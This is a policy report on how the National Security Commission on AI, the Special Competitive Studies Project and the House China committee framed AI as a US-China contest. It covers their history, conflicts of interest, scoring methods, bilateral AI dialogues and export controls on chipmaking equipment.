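# AI as a contest with China: the National Security Commission on AI, the Special Competitive Studies Project and the House China committee

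## The three bodies and how they are connected

Since 2021, three connected bodies in Washington have described advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a contest between the United States and China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary commission that Congress created in 2018 to advise it and the President. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a private non-profit that the commission's leaders started in October 2021 to carry on its work. The House Select Committee on China (the House China committee), whose full name refers to "strategic competition" with the Chinese Communist Party, is a panel of sitting members of Congress formed in January 2023. In their documents, the United States and China are the main parties and other countries play supporting roles. In this report, "two-country framing" refers to that description.

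These bodies are an influential part of the American national-security establishment, but the White House, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies make policy. The NSCAI could only recommend it, and the same is true of SCSP. The House China committee needs the rest of Congress to turn its proposals into law.

### The commission

Congress created the NSCAI in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, the annual defence policy law, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. According to the American Institute of Physics, the key lawmaker behind the provision was Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats. In May 2018, Senators Ernst and Cortez Masto had already proposed a similar commission. Their bill, the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*, listed American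 competitiveness in AI as the first topic to study, followed by ways to "maintain a technological advantage". The enacted law also directed the commission to consider how the country could remain competitive, so the idea of a competition was part of its mandate from the start.

The law provided for 15 commissioners. The Secretary of Defense chose two and the Secretary of Commerce one. The chairs and ranking members (the senior members of the minority party) of six congressional committees each chose one of the other 12. Inside Defense, a trade publication, worked out from congressional records who had picked whom. Mac Thornberry, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Armed Services Committee, appointed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, appointed Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. Schmidt became the commission's chair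 and Work its vice chair.

Many of their colleagues ran businesses that sold technology to the government or hoped to. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle and Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, and the companies were then fighting in court over a huge Pentagon cloud contract. Andrew Moore had just taken over AI at Google's cloud division, and Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research labs. Gilman Louie had founded In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund, and Chris Darby was running it. Darby got the seat only because the Senate Ethics Committee advised that the first choice, Senator Martin Heinrich, could not serve. Other members were academics and engineers, including a university president and a group supervisor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

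The commission had little formal power. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* put its budget at $10 million and said that this and 22 months would probably not be enough to shape the future of AI. A federal judge who later examined the statute found that it gave the commission two duties, to carry out a review and to report the results, but no power to issue subpoenas or make binding decisions. The commission's place in the government was also in dispute. The act put it in the executive branch, but Trump (2018), in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, objected that members of Congress could not appoint 12 of the 15 commissioners to an executive body. He said his administration would treat the commission as a separate, independent entity.

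Still, an advisory body can matter a lot when it advises the people who appointed it. Senior members of the congressional committees that write law on defence, intelligence and commerce appointed most of the commissioners. Congress extended the commission's life by a year, to October 2021, and its final report of March 2021 ran to about 750 pages. The Washington Times (2021) noted that the report set out how Congress should allocate money agency by agency, from $1 billion for the office that oversees the intelligence agencies down to $1 million for the State Department to track public opinion. By the commission's own count, reported in ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October*, more than 19 of its recommendations went into the defence act for fiscal year 2021. That is a real record, though the count doesn't show which of those ideas Congress would have adopted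 anyway.

### The lawsuit over secrecy

The commission worked in private for its first year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, lists five meetings of the full commission between March 2019 and January 2020. The commission announced none of them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and opened none to the public. It also received more than 100 briefings in its first year.

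EPIC asked for the records, did not receive them, and sued on 27 September 2019. It relied mainly on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires bodies that advise the government to announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public and make their papers available without waiting for a request.

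The government first argued that the commission was not an agency, so the Freedom of Information Act did not apply. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this in December 2019, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that too, in a second opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020). One reason was that Congress had created another commission, on cyberspace, in the same defence act and had expressly exempted it from both the Freedom of Information Act and the advisory committee law, but had not exempted the NSCAI. McFadden did dismiss EPIC's claims under a third statute, on administrative procedure, because the commission had so little authority of its own.

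After the second ruling the commission had to hold public meetings and release its papers as it went along. The two sides settled in July 2021, and Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) quoted EPIC calling the case "a great success". The released records included emails from Schmidt, Catz and Jassy, and an early report on Chinese surveillance. By EPIC's account, that report described the consequences of China's use of AI as "draconian" and called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI.

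EPIC remained unhappy with the result. The final report recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and a task force on legal limits, but it proposed no binding limits for Congress to enact and did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. The public could watch the commission finish its work, but not the year in which the commissioners chose their subjects and set up their working groups.

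### Schmidt's investments

A separate complaint concerned an investment by Schmidt. In October 2022 the business network CNBC reported that, five months after his appointment, he had invested in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI in products for firms that manage freight. CNBC found the investment in a commercial database. According to the version of the story that Newsio carried, there was "no indication that Schmidt broke any ethics rules" or did anything unlawful, and the commission was by design an outside group of people from industry.

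Slashdot's headline, *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments*, leaves out that Schmidt filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form, whose existence came to light through EPIC's lawsuit. A fairer complaint is that he reported his interests to the government but the public had no ready way to see them.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised the matter that December in a letter to the Secretary of Defense. According to *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022), a release from her office, Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in companies focused on AI. The commission he chaired had urged the government to raise its spending on AI to $32 billion a year by 2026, and the Senate's version of a defence bill had set aside an extra $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations.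 Warren wrote that Schmidt's investments and the lack of public disclosure "create the appearance" of influence-peddling, and she asked the Pentagon to find out whether there was more to it than appearance.

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argued that Schmidt warned policymakers about China's AI industry while pursuing personal and business connections with it. It also argued that a request for commission staff to help find people for his personal meetings raised possible ethical problems. EPIC argued more broadly in a later article that executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon, which regularly compete for defence contracts, were advising on how much AI the government should buy.

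Schmidt and Work partly answered this concern in their letter opening the NSCAI's *Final Report*. They wrote that the business leaders were the members most frustrated by the government's slowness, because they knew large institutions could adopt AI. That is a sensible reason to have business leaders on the commission, but a weaker reason to rely on them for the size of the budget. Several commissioners or their employers stood to gain if Congress believed the commission's warning about China. This conflict of interest does not show that the warning was wrong, but the spending proposals in particular need support from people who did not stand to gain.

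### From public commission to private foundation

The NSCAI closed at the start of October 2021. On 5 October Schmidt announced its successor. The press release, SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), gave roles to the commission's two leaders, with Schmidt as head and Work as a board member. It named Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, as chief executive. Thornberry, who had put Schmidt on the commission three years earlier and had since left Congress, also joined the board. The other two members of the bipartisan board were Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defence, and Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser.

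SCSP modeled itself on a Cold War effort, the Special Studies Project. Nelson Rockefeller, later governor of New York and vice president, launched it in 1956 and had Henry Kissinger lead it. The project gathered prominent thinkers to study the country's main problems and propose a strategy. In SCSP's press release, Kissinger, by then 98, said, "We are at a similar historical moment today."

Schmidt funded SCSP. Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* that he was committing his own money, and the press release described SCSP as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. Tax filings published by ProPublica show that SCSP has remained closely tied to him. They list Schmidt, who chairs SCSP, as president of a family foundation whose other officers and staff include SCSP's chief executive and executive vice president.

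SCSP's leaders treat the commission and SCSP as one continuous effort. The introduction to SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024) says "we first started our work" at the commission and then continued it at SCSP. But the two differ considerably in law. Congress gave the commission its mandate, and a court made it open its meetings after EPIC sued. SCSP is a private foundation that sets its own agenda, and the open-meetings rules do not cover its ordinary work. It also has no statutory reporting date or end date.

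SCSP runs an AI Expo in Washington, where technology companies, officials and the military meet. A reporter for Fortune (2025) who attended in June 2025 credited Schmidt with a big part in connecting Silicon Valley and Washington, and said the event reflected his view that AI, business, geopolitics and defence belong together.

### The House China committee

The House of Representatives set up its select committee on China in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, was its first chair, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, took over when Gallagher left Congress in April 2024. The first ranking member was Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat. By August 2026 Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, held that post, and Krishnamoorthi was still on the committee.

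Unlike the NSCAI, the committee can issue subpoenas, which compel people to hand over documents or testify. It also holds hearings and publishes investigations. Much of its daily work is less formal, and AI is only one of its subjects. Releases from the House Select Committee on China (2026) for August and September 2026 cover a hearing on import controls, a report on Harvard's links with Chinese institutions, and letters to officials about a payments company, online scam centres and forced labour. People can refuse the committee's invitations. In September 2026, according to Moolenaar, TikTok backed out of a public roundtable it had agreed to join.

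The committee cannot pass a bill. Its members introduce legislation like anyone else in the House, and other committees then decide what happens to it. For example, Moolenaar's GUARD Act, which would require national-security reviews of robots from China and other adversaries, cleared a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 1 September 2026.

This committee is less closely linked to the other two bodies than the NSCAI and SCSP are to each other. It shares no chair or funder with them, and is connected to them mostly by subject matter and a common audience in Congress. The NSCAI did serve as a template for a later proposal. In September 2025 Moolenaar (2025) offered an amendment to create a National Security Commission on Advanced Robotics, with 12 members whom congressional leaders would help choose. His draft placed the new commission in the legislative branch, which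 would avoid the objection Trump had raised in 2018.

The House China committee is easy to confuse with the older, separate US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint the commission's 12 members, who are not members of Congress. The commission holds hearings and sends Congress a report with recommendations every year. Like the NSCAI, it is an advisory body, but it is permanent and covers the whole economic and security relationship with China.

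### Chips and models: the basic terms

In August 2026 Moolenaar wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, asking it to make clear that a rule on the checks required of chip factories was still in effect. The bureau runs most American export controls, which require companies to get a government licence, which is often refused, before selling listed goods or technology abroad. Some of these controls also cover foreign products made with American technology, so they bind foreign firms too.

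Chipmaking equipment means the machines that produce semiconductors. The most advanced machines come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, so if the United States bans sales to China, China can still buy from Dutch and Japanese companies unless their governments impose similar restrictions.

The remaining two terms concern AI models. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can do this without a copy of the stronger model, using only its answers. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody can reliably withdraw those numbers once they are published.

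## How AI came to be described as a contest between two countries

### The commission's argument

The NSCAI's final report of March 2021 already contained most of the framing of AI as a contest between two countries. Schmidt and Work outlined it in their opening letter, and the commissioners developed it more fully in chapter 9, "A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation."

The argument starts from AI's reach. The NSCAI's two leaders wrote that AI "courses through so many adjacent technologies", and the commissioners called it a new pillar of strategic competition that also intensifies competition in the older pillars. Their reasoning was largely economic. They argued that the country with the most productive and resilient economy would be best placed to lead the world, so a technology that touches nearly every industry is a source of power well beyond the battlefield.

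The commissioners argued that China had the means and the will to take the lead. Chinese companies had made important advances in language processing and facial recognition, and they were building 5G networks around the world. The government had AI plans for ministries, universities and companies. The United States generally still ranked ahead in the leading indexes, but the commissioners thought the gap was closing quickly. They gave China "a reasonable chance of overtaking" the United States as the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade.

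They admitted that none of this would trouble them on national-security grounds if China did not have a single-party authoritarian government that threatened American interests. Their case for treating China as a security threat rather than a commercial rival therefore depends on the claim about values. Schmidt and Work called China's use of AI on its own population "a chilling precedent" and said the Chinese government was increasingly using AI for repression and surveillance abroad too.

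The commissioners concluded that the United States must organise to win. They wanted a national technology strategy and a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, chaired by the vice president. By their figures, federal research spending had fallen from above 2% of GDP in the 1970s to 0.7% in 2018. Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions in the years ahead.

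In their forecast, the commissioners did not say how to measure which country is the "leading center of AI innovation". Without a measure, it is hard to tell when either country has won, so a reader could accept everything they wrote about China and still doubt that the contest can have a winner.

Parts of the report are hard to reconcile with its conclusion. Schmidt and Work wrote that AI "will not stay in the domain of superpowers". They expected criminals and terrorists, as well as states, to launch AI-powered cyberattacks and put AI software on commercial drones, and beating China would do little to prevent that. The commissioners also warned that dramatic steps to cut ties with China could harm Americans, since academics and companies in both countries often benefited from those ties. They preferred "targeted disentanglement", which meant separating the sectors that matter most for security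 while other research and trade continued. They also proposed a regular, high-level dialogue with China on emerging technologies.

### What losing would look like

SCSP described the stakes more vividly when it released its first report in September 2022. In the press release, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022), board member Nadia Schadlow called China America's "chief ideological opponent", its largest economic competitor, its "most capable technology peer" and its most threatening military rival.

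*A Contested Future*, the introduction to SCSP's report, includes a scenario headed "What Does Losing Look Like?" In it, China gains power mainly through other countries' dependence on it. Countries that rely on Chinese networks, platforms and components become unwilling to cross Beijing in a crisis, and some American allies gradually align with it. China captures trillions of dollars from the next wave of technologies. Its controlled version of the internet spreads, and its cheap autonomous weapons erode the American military's advantage. China annexes Taiwan, which produced 92% of leading-edge chips at the time of the report, and cuts off the supply. The American economy falls into a depression.

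SCSP called a losing scenario plausible but gave no probability for it, and the scenario combines many events that could happen separately. The mechanism is credible, and SCSP's best example was 5G, where Chinese-backed companies were on their way to controlling network hardware in much of the world before Washington intervened. But AI was only one of three technologies, alongside 5G and chips, in SCSP's account of how the United States had got into trouble. Much of the damage in the scenario also does not depend on who has the best AI models; taking Taiwan, for instance, would be a military decision.

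In its 2022 report, SCSP also described 2025 to 2030 as the critical window, partly because China's ageing population and slowing economy might make its leaders more willing to take risks before their own opportunity passed. It judged that the United States had "a small lead" in AI but that China was catching up quickly.

### A strategy modelled on 1950

In the same introduction, SCSP wrote that the United States "cannot rerun the Cold War playbook". Less than two years later, in May 2024, it modelled its *Vision for Competitiveness* on NSC-68, one of the Cold War's defining documents.

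NSC-68 was a top-secret paper for President Truman's National Security Council. Truman asked for a review of American strategy after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and the communists took power in China soon afterward. Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, led the work, and the paper circulated in April 1950. NSC-68 described a world split between two irreconcilable ideologies and a Soviet Union determined to dominate it, and called for a military build-up and a worldwide strategy of containment. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later said the paper was meant to "so bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" that the president could make a decision and officials would carry it out.

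SCSP said it took inspiration from the "purpose, clarity, and structure" of NSC-68. Much of what SCSP proposed, such as new partnerships with private technology companies, addresses the present rather than repeating NSC-68's policies. But Nitze's group wrote NSC-68 to force a decision about an enemy whose aims they took as settled, and Acheson's remark is a good reason to read a paper modeled on it as advocacy.

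In the 2024 paper, SCSP also grouped China with Russia, Iran and North Korea as an "Axis of Disruptors", which it described as a "tacit coalition" of similarly governed countries that want to upend the world order. Its main evidence was that China, Iran and North Korea were helping to sustain Russia's invasion of Ukraine. SCSP conceded that the four countries' actions "may not yet be synchronized in time and space". The grouping makes sense as a description of the war, but it adds little to the case about AI, where SCSP still saw China as the only serious competitor.

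SCSP acknowledged China's problems, including a property crisis, high youth unemployment and a shrinking population, but argued that these pressures could make China more aggressive. By that reasoning, mobilisation is justified whether China is strong or weak, so it is hard to think of news from China that would count against mobilising.

The core of the paper is a comparison of three courses of action, in the section SCSP's *What Does Winning Look Like?*:

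- **Staying on the present course.** SCSP credited the Trump and Biden administrations with stronger alliances and new industrial policy since 2017. It rejected their approach because it had not deterred Russia from attacking Ukraine or Iran from attacking Israel, and because further failures could push Americans towards isolationism.
- **Disengagement and isolation.** SCSP expected Russia to test NATO, Japan and South Korea to consider nuclear weapons of their own, and Taiwan to have little chance of staying free. American technology would also suffer from losing foreign talent, capital and research partners.
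- **Mobilising the "free world".** SCSP chose this course, which combines heavy investment in AI and other technologies with military modernisation, closer alliances and a rebuilt industrial base.

SCSP's list follows NSC-68 closely. Nitze's group had compared continuing as before, isolation, war and a rapid build-up of the free world's strength, and SCSP left out only war. SCSP's case against isolation is strong, but few people who doubt the race framing want isolation. A more useful comparison would have included a course in which the United States invests heavily and also negotiates limits with China. SCSP also examined the political, economic, military and technological risks of the two courses it rejected, but not those of mobilisation.

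It describes victory broadly. Democracies would have the greatest prosperity and no supply-chain vulnerabilities, the internet would be open and resilient, and the "existential challenges" to the order would be isolated. Even a very successful country might never meet all those conditions, so the contest has no obvious end.

### Keeping score

SCSP has done more than the commission did to measure the contest. SCSP's *Welcome to the Arena*, published in January 2025 for the incoming Trump administration, compares the two countries in twelve technologies. For each technology, it assesses which country is ahead and how the balance is changing, and gives a level of confidence for both judgments.

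SCSP gave AI a verdict of "contested" and a direction of "contested", with moderate confidence in each. The key findings at the front of the same document contradict this, at least in the ordinary meaning of the words, by listing AI among the technologies in which the United States "maintains leadership". The underlying evidence was mixed. American private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times China's, and a handful of American companies had produced most of the world's foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. China had more developers of large language models than any other country, and its open-weight models were among the most downloaded in the world.

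In 2026 SCSP replaced this method with a Tech Scorecard. Analysts pick a set of metrics for each technology and sort them into five categories: innovation, industrial capacity, market, talent and "national leverage", which covers government strategy, regulation and alliances. They score each country from 1 to 5 on every metric and give each metric high, medium or low importance. The category score is in effect a weighted average:

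category score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

The weights can decide the result. In an invented example, the United States scores 5 and China 3 on one metric, while on another the United States scores 2 and China 5. With equal weights, China leads by 4 to 3.5. If the first metric counts three times as much, the United States leads by 4.25 to 3.5. SCSP acknowledges that expert judgement is subjective and that Chinese data may be missing or wrong. It uses several experts and a written rubric to limit the problem, and it declines to combine the five categories into one number.

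SCSP's *The Tech Scorecard Methodology* has experts choose an overall label, but the labels set different standards for the two countries. A "US lead" requires a decisive advantage in both current capability and future trajectory, one that China could not close within five years without a major shift or breakthrough. A "China lead" requires a dominant market position or technological superiority, with high barriers to an American recovery. China can therefore qualify through market dominance without superior technology.

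As of late November 2026, SCSP's *State of Competition* (2026) listed five scorecards, none of them on AI itself, so SCSP's latest verdict on AI, the technology it was founded to follow, was still the one from January 2025. The dates and summaries below come from SCSP's *Publications* and, for robotics, SCSP's *The Robot Deficit*.

| Technology | Date | SCSP's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI (older method) | January 2025 | Contested |
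| Robotics for advanced manufacturing | March 2026 | China has a decisive lead |
| Autonomous vehicles | April 2026 | Better American technology, which weak industrial capacity and regulatory support neutralise |
| Quantum | June 2026 | The United States leads slightly |
| Biotechnology | September 2026 | The United States leads, but China is closing the gap |
| Small modular reactors | October 2026 | The United States leads in innovation, China in building and deploying |

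The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) tends to find the United States better at inventing things and China better at making and using them at scale.

The scorecard compares only two countries and counts allies only as one source of a country's leverage. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands, whose machines are essential to advanced chips, has its own score. The scorecard also leaves out accidents that would hurt both countries whichever was ahead, and the commission's worry about criminals and terrorists.

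### The 2021 forecast so far

The commission's forecast covers the decade to about 2031, so a little over half of that period has passed. In April 2026 the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, gave the forecast considerable support. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that China had almost closed the gap in model performance and was ahead in patents, publications and industrial robots. It also reported that few technology experts were still moving to the United States.

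Joe Wilkins of the news site Futurism, citing the same Stanford report, wrote that private investment in AI the previous year was $258.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That is a ratio of about 21 to 1, up from almost 9 to 1 in 2023. These figures leave out state money, which matters more in China, but Chinese developers still seem to have come much closer in performance while falling further behind in private funding.

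The Stanford comparison predates the American models of autumn 2026. As of December, the strongest public models all come from American companies, which also have stronger unreleased models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind, so China has not overtaken the United States at the frontier. The commissioners were right that China would be a close competitor, and someone who measured "AI innovation" by papers, patents or open-weight models could already say it had taken the lead. None of this evidence can refute the commissioners' forecast, because a "reasonable chance" is too vague.

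### Is it really one race?

By July 2025 the White House had titled a plan "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) disputed the idea of a single finish line and a single victor, arguing that the United States and China are not converging on the same path.

Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told the House China committee in written testimony in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. But China, he argued, has put more of its effort into spreading AI through industry. Its "AI+" programme, for example, aims to push adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes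 how open models help by making it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics.

One reply is that China's aims are changing. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalled that several experts had long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI is near and hugely important. But Xiao Qian, a deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the United States should jointly advance AI safety") (Xiao, 2026) that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, two leading Chinese AI companies, had recently spoken about AGI in public. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, added that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, AI far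 beyond human ability. The other reply is that industrial adoption is also a contest. On this view, Chan may be right about what China is doing and the rivalry just as real, but the United States would then have to compete in factories as well as data centres.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity shift the balance of power only once they have spread through a whole economy, which takes decades and a broad base of engineers. Being first to invent them matters less. Japan led in several high-technology industries in the 1980s, but the United States spread computing more widely and stayed ahead. Ding's argument is a serious problem for accounts of the contest that focus on who has the best model. It doesn't especially favor China, though, because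 Ding has also found that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them.

SCSP can fairly answer that its scorecard already counts adoption and production. It also says that in some emerging technologies the first country to dominate gains an enduring advantage. AI might be one of these technologies if it speeds up its own development, because a lead of a few months could then grow instead of fading. Ding's historical cases can't settle whether this will happen, because earlier technologies such as electricity could not do research to improve themselves. The objection is strongest if AI progress stays gradual, and it weakens as AI becomes able to do more of the research itself.

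In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, warned that the language of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. When one side hears that the other is racing, it speeds up, which gives the other side evidence of a race. Thompson described the everyday version of this reasoning, which is that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. Many of the people who told Thompson this had first said they were not experts on China.

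American talk of a race probably did not start the competition with China. In 2017, the year before Congress created the NSCAI, Beijing adopted its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the commission can hardly have caused it. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". But talk of a race can still make the competition harder to control. Chinese state media called the same idea a "Cold War playbook", which suggests that years of talk about winning have made American proposals for restraint harder to believe.

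### The dialogue, five years later

The commission proposed a dialogue in which the two governments would look for ways to cooperate on problems such as climate change and disaster relief, and would air specific concerns about each other's use of new technologies. They held one official AI dialogue in May 2024 and then, by Xiao's account, no formal talks for two years. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks in Beijing in May 2026.

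When Xi visited Washington that September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. The arrangement is narrower than the commission's plan, which also covered biotechnology and other fields. But the incident channel is a practical step missing from the commission's outline, and the subject is now the danger of the technology itself. Neither government agreed to slow AI development. Trump had written before the visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said afterwards that he still intended to outpace China.

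In its newsletter of 29 September, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, SCSP (2026) tried to explain why two governments that rejected restraint had agreed to manage risks together. Channing Lee, SCSP's director for global partnerships, argued that Americans are debating safety against speed, while China's main tension is between control and speed. Chinese security officials worry that AI will weaken the Communist Party's hold on information and social order, but economic ministries want companies to adopt it as fast as possible.

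Lee's best evidence was an essay that month by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security, which included the danger that a fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. Chen called for stronger Party leadership and more domestic technology, but not for a slowdown. Lee acknowledged that China also has researchers working on loss of control, and that the internet regulator recognises the problem in its latest framework, but judged that they have much less influence than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Lee also asked whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" of AI.

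Lee's account of China is more careful than the one SCSP gave in 2024. Lee describes ministries and companies with different interests, while the *Vision* mostly described a single adversary with a single plan. Lee's account also implies that the two governments could use the same words in the new dialogue and mean different things.

Chinese concern about losing control of AI may have grown since then. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not include a call to slow down, however. A few days later, Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen and said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott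 Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting added little detail.

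## What allies and partners are asked to do

None of the three bodies thought the United States could manage the contest with China alone. The NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order* (2021), chapter 15 of its final report, begins by saying that the country cannot counter its authoritarian rivals' ambitions in technology "if it acts alone". Across their documents, the three bodies want other countries to develop technology and rules with the United States, keep chipmaking equipment from China, and buy American or allied technology instead of Chinese.

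"Allies and partners" usually appear together in the documents. Allies have a defence treaty with the United States, while partners are other governments it works with. The most costly requests go to two allies, the Netherlands and Japan.

### Developing technology and writing rules

The NSCAI wanted the State Department to lead an international strategy for science and technology. At its centre would be an Emerging Technology Coalition of like-minded countries, which would coordinate their policies in seven areas:

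- standards and norms for secure, trusted technology
- joint research on AI and digital infrastructure
- human rights and democracy, including action against censorship and abusive surveillance
- data-sharing between members
- promoting and protecting innovation, particularly through export controls, investment screening and safer supply chains
- AI talent, through exchanges and compatible qualifications
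- an International Digital Democracy Initiative, which would coordinate foreign aid so that poorer countries could adopt AI and networks compatible with democratic values

The commissioners also proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute, where allies would pool researchers and money. They called it a model for "equitable, multilateral research", but it would be an American project that allies joined on fairly generous terms. Its physical centre would be in the United States, the US National Science Foundation would be the anchor partner, and Washington would pay the start-up costs.

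SCSP added its own versions in 2022, in the foreign-policy chapter of its first report, *Remaking U.S. Global Leadership in the Age of Technology Competition*. A "DemTech Alliance" of leading democracies would coordinate regulation and investment, starting with the lists of priority technologies that countries such as Australia and Canada already had. A "DemTech Bank" would pool allied money for digital infrastructure abroad, as a counterpart to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created. SCSP also suggested a small group including Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Finland and the European Union (EU) to get ahead on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. This was probably its most practical idea, because the group's members have companies that make the equipment.

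In its 2024 *Vision for Competitiveness*, SCSP extended the idea to the military and called for "interchangeable" allied forces. Allies already try to make their forces interoperable, meaning able to fight side by side. Interchangeable forces could also stand in for one another, using the same munitions, software and data. The United States buys far more weapons than any ally, so it would probably have the most influence over the common designs.

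No government has founded the coalition, the research institute or the DemTech Bank in the form the two bodies proposed. The State Department opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in 2022, which partly met the NSCAI's complaint that allies did not know whom to contact about AI. More than 60 countries signed a Declaration for the Future of the Internet that year, a much smaller commitment than sharing a budget. The US-EU Trade and Technology Council, which SCSP hoped to link with alliances in Asia, last met in April 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development, which the NSCAI had counted on for part of its digital aid.

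AUKUS is the closest thing to interchangeable forces. Since September 2024, the pact has let Australia, Britain and the United States trade much of their defence technology without individual licences. On AI, governments have mostly cooperated on supply chains. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries with important parts of the AI supply chain. The news site Nippon.com reported further plans in November 2026, in *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*. Supply chains were only one part of the NSCAI's plan, and its ideas on human rights and shared data have received much less attention.

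### Keeping chipmaking equipment from China

In chapter 14, *Technology Protection*, the NSCAI called export controls "imperfect instruments" for competition in AI because the US and Chinese economies were closely connected and the same components went into commercial and military products. The commissioners thought controls on AI algorithms would probably fail because anyone could get them. They considered chipmaking equipment a better target because very few companies made it and none of the largest were in China.

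The commission's *Blueprint for Action* for that chapter gives the detailed plan, which concentrated on lithography machines. These use light to print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). An older type uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and its best versions, called immersion machines, print through a layer of water. The commissioners wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt "presumptive denial", which means refusing a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it. The policy would cover high-end equipment able to make chips at 16 nanometres and below. These figures are industry labels for generations of chips, with smaller numbers for more advanced ones. The aim was to stay two generations ahead of China.

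In 2021, the NSCAI also urged allies to pass laws that would let them impose export controls on their own. Many had no such power and left decisions to the EU or to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on military and dual-use goods.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an arrangement in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Dutch government restricted exports of the three most advanced DUV immersion machines made by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. These controls were close to what the NSCAI had proposed, and each government imposed them under its own law.

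The arrangement left large gaps, which the House China committee investigated for 11 months before publishing *Selling the Forges of the Future* in October 2025. The committee obtained sales data from the five companies that make 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research of the United States. Chinese customers paid them $38 billion in 2024, which was 39% of their combined revenue and 66% more than in 2022. The committee did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

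One gap was that the controls left out a slightly older machine, the NXT:1980i, which can still make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently. After the Dutch restricted ASML's best DUV models, Chinese orders for those still covered by licences fell to zero, but orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China's share of the lithography machines ASML sold rose from 29% in 2022 to 59% in 2024. Its 2024 share by value was only 36%, because it was buying the cheaper models.

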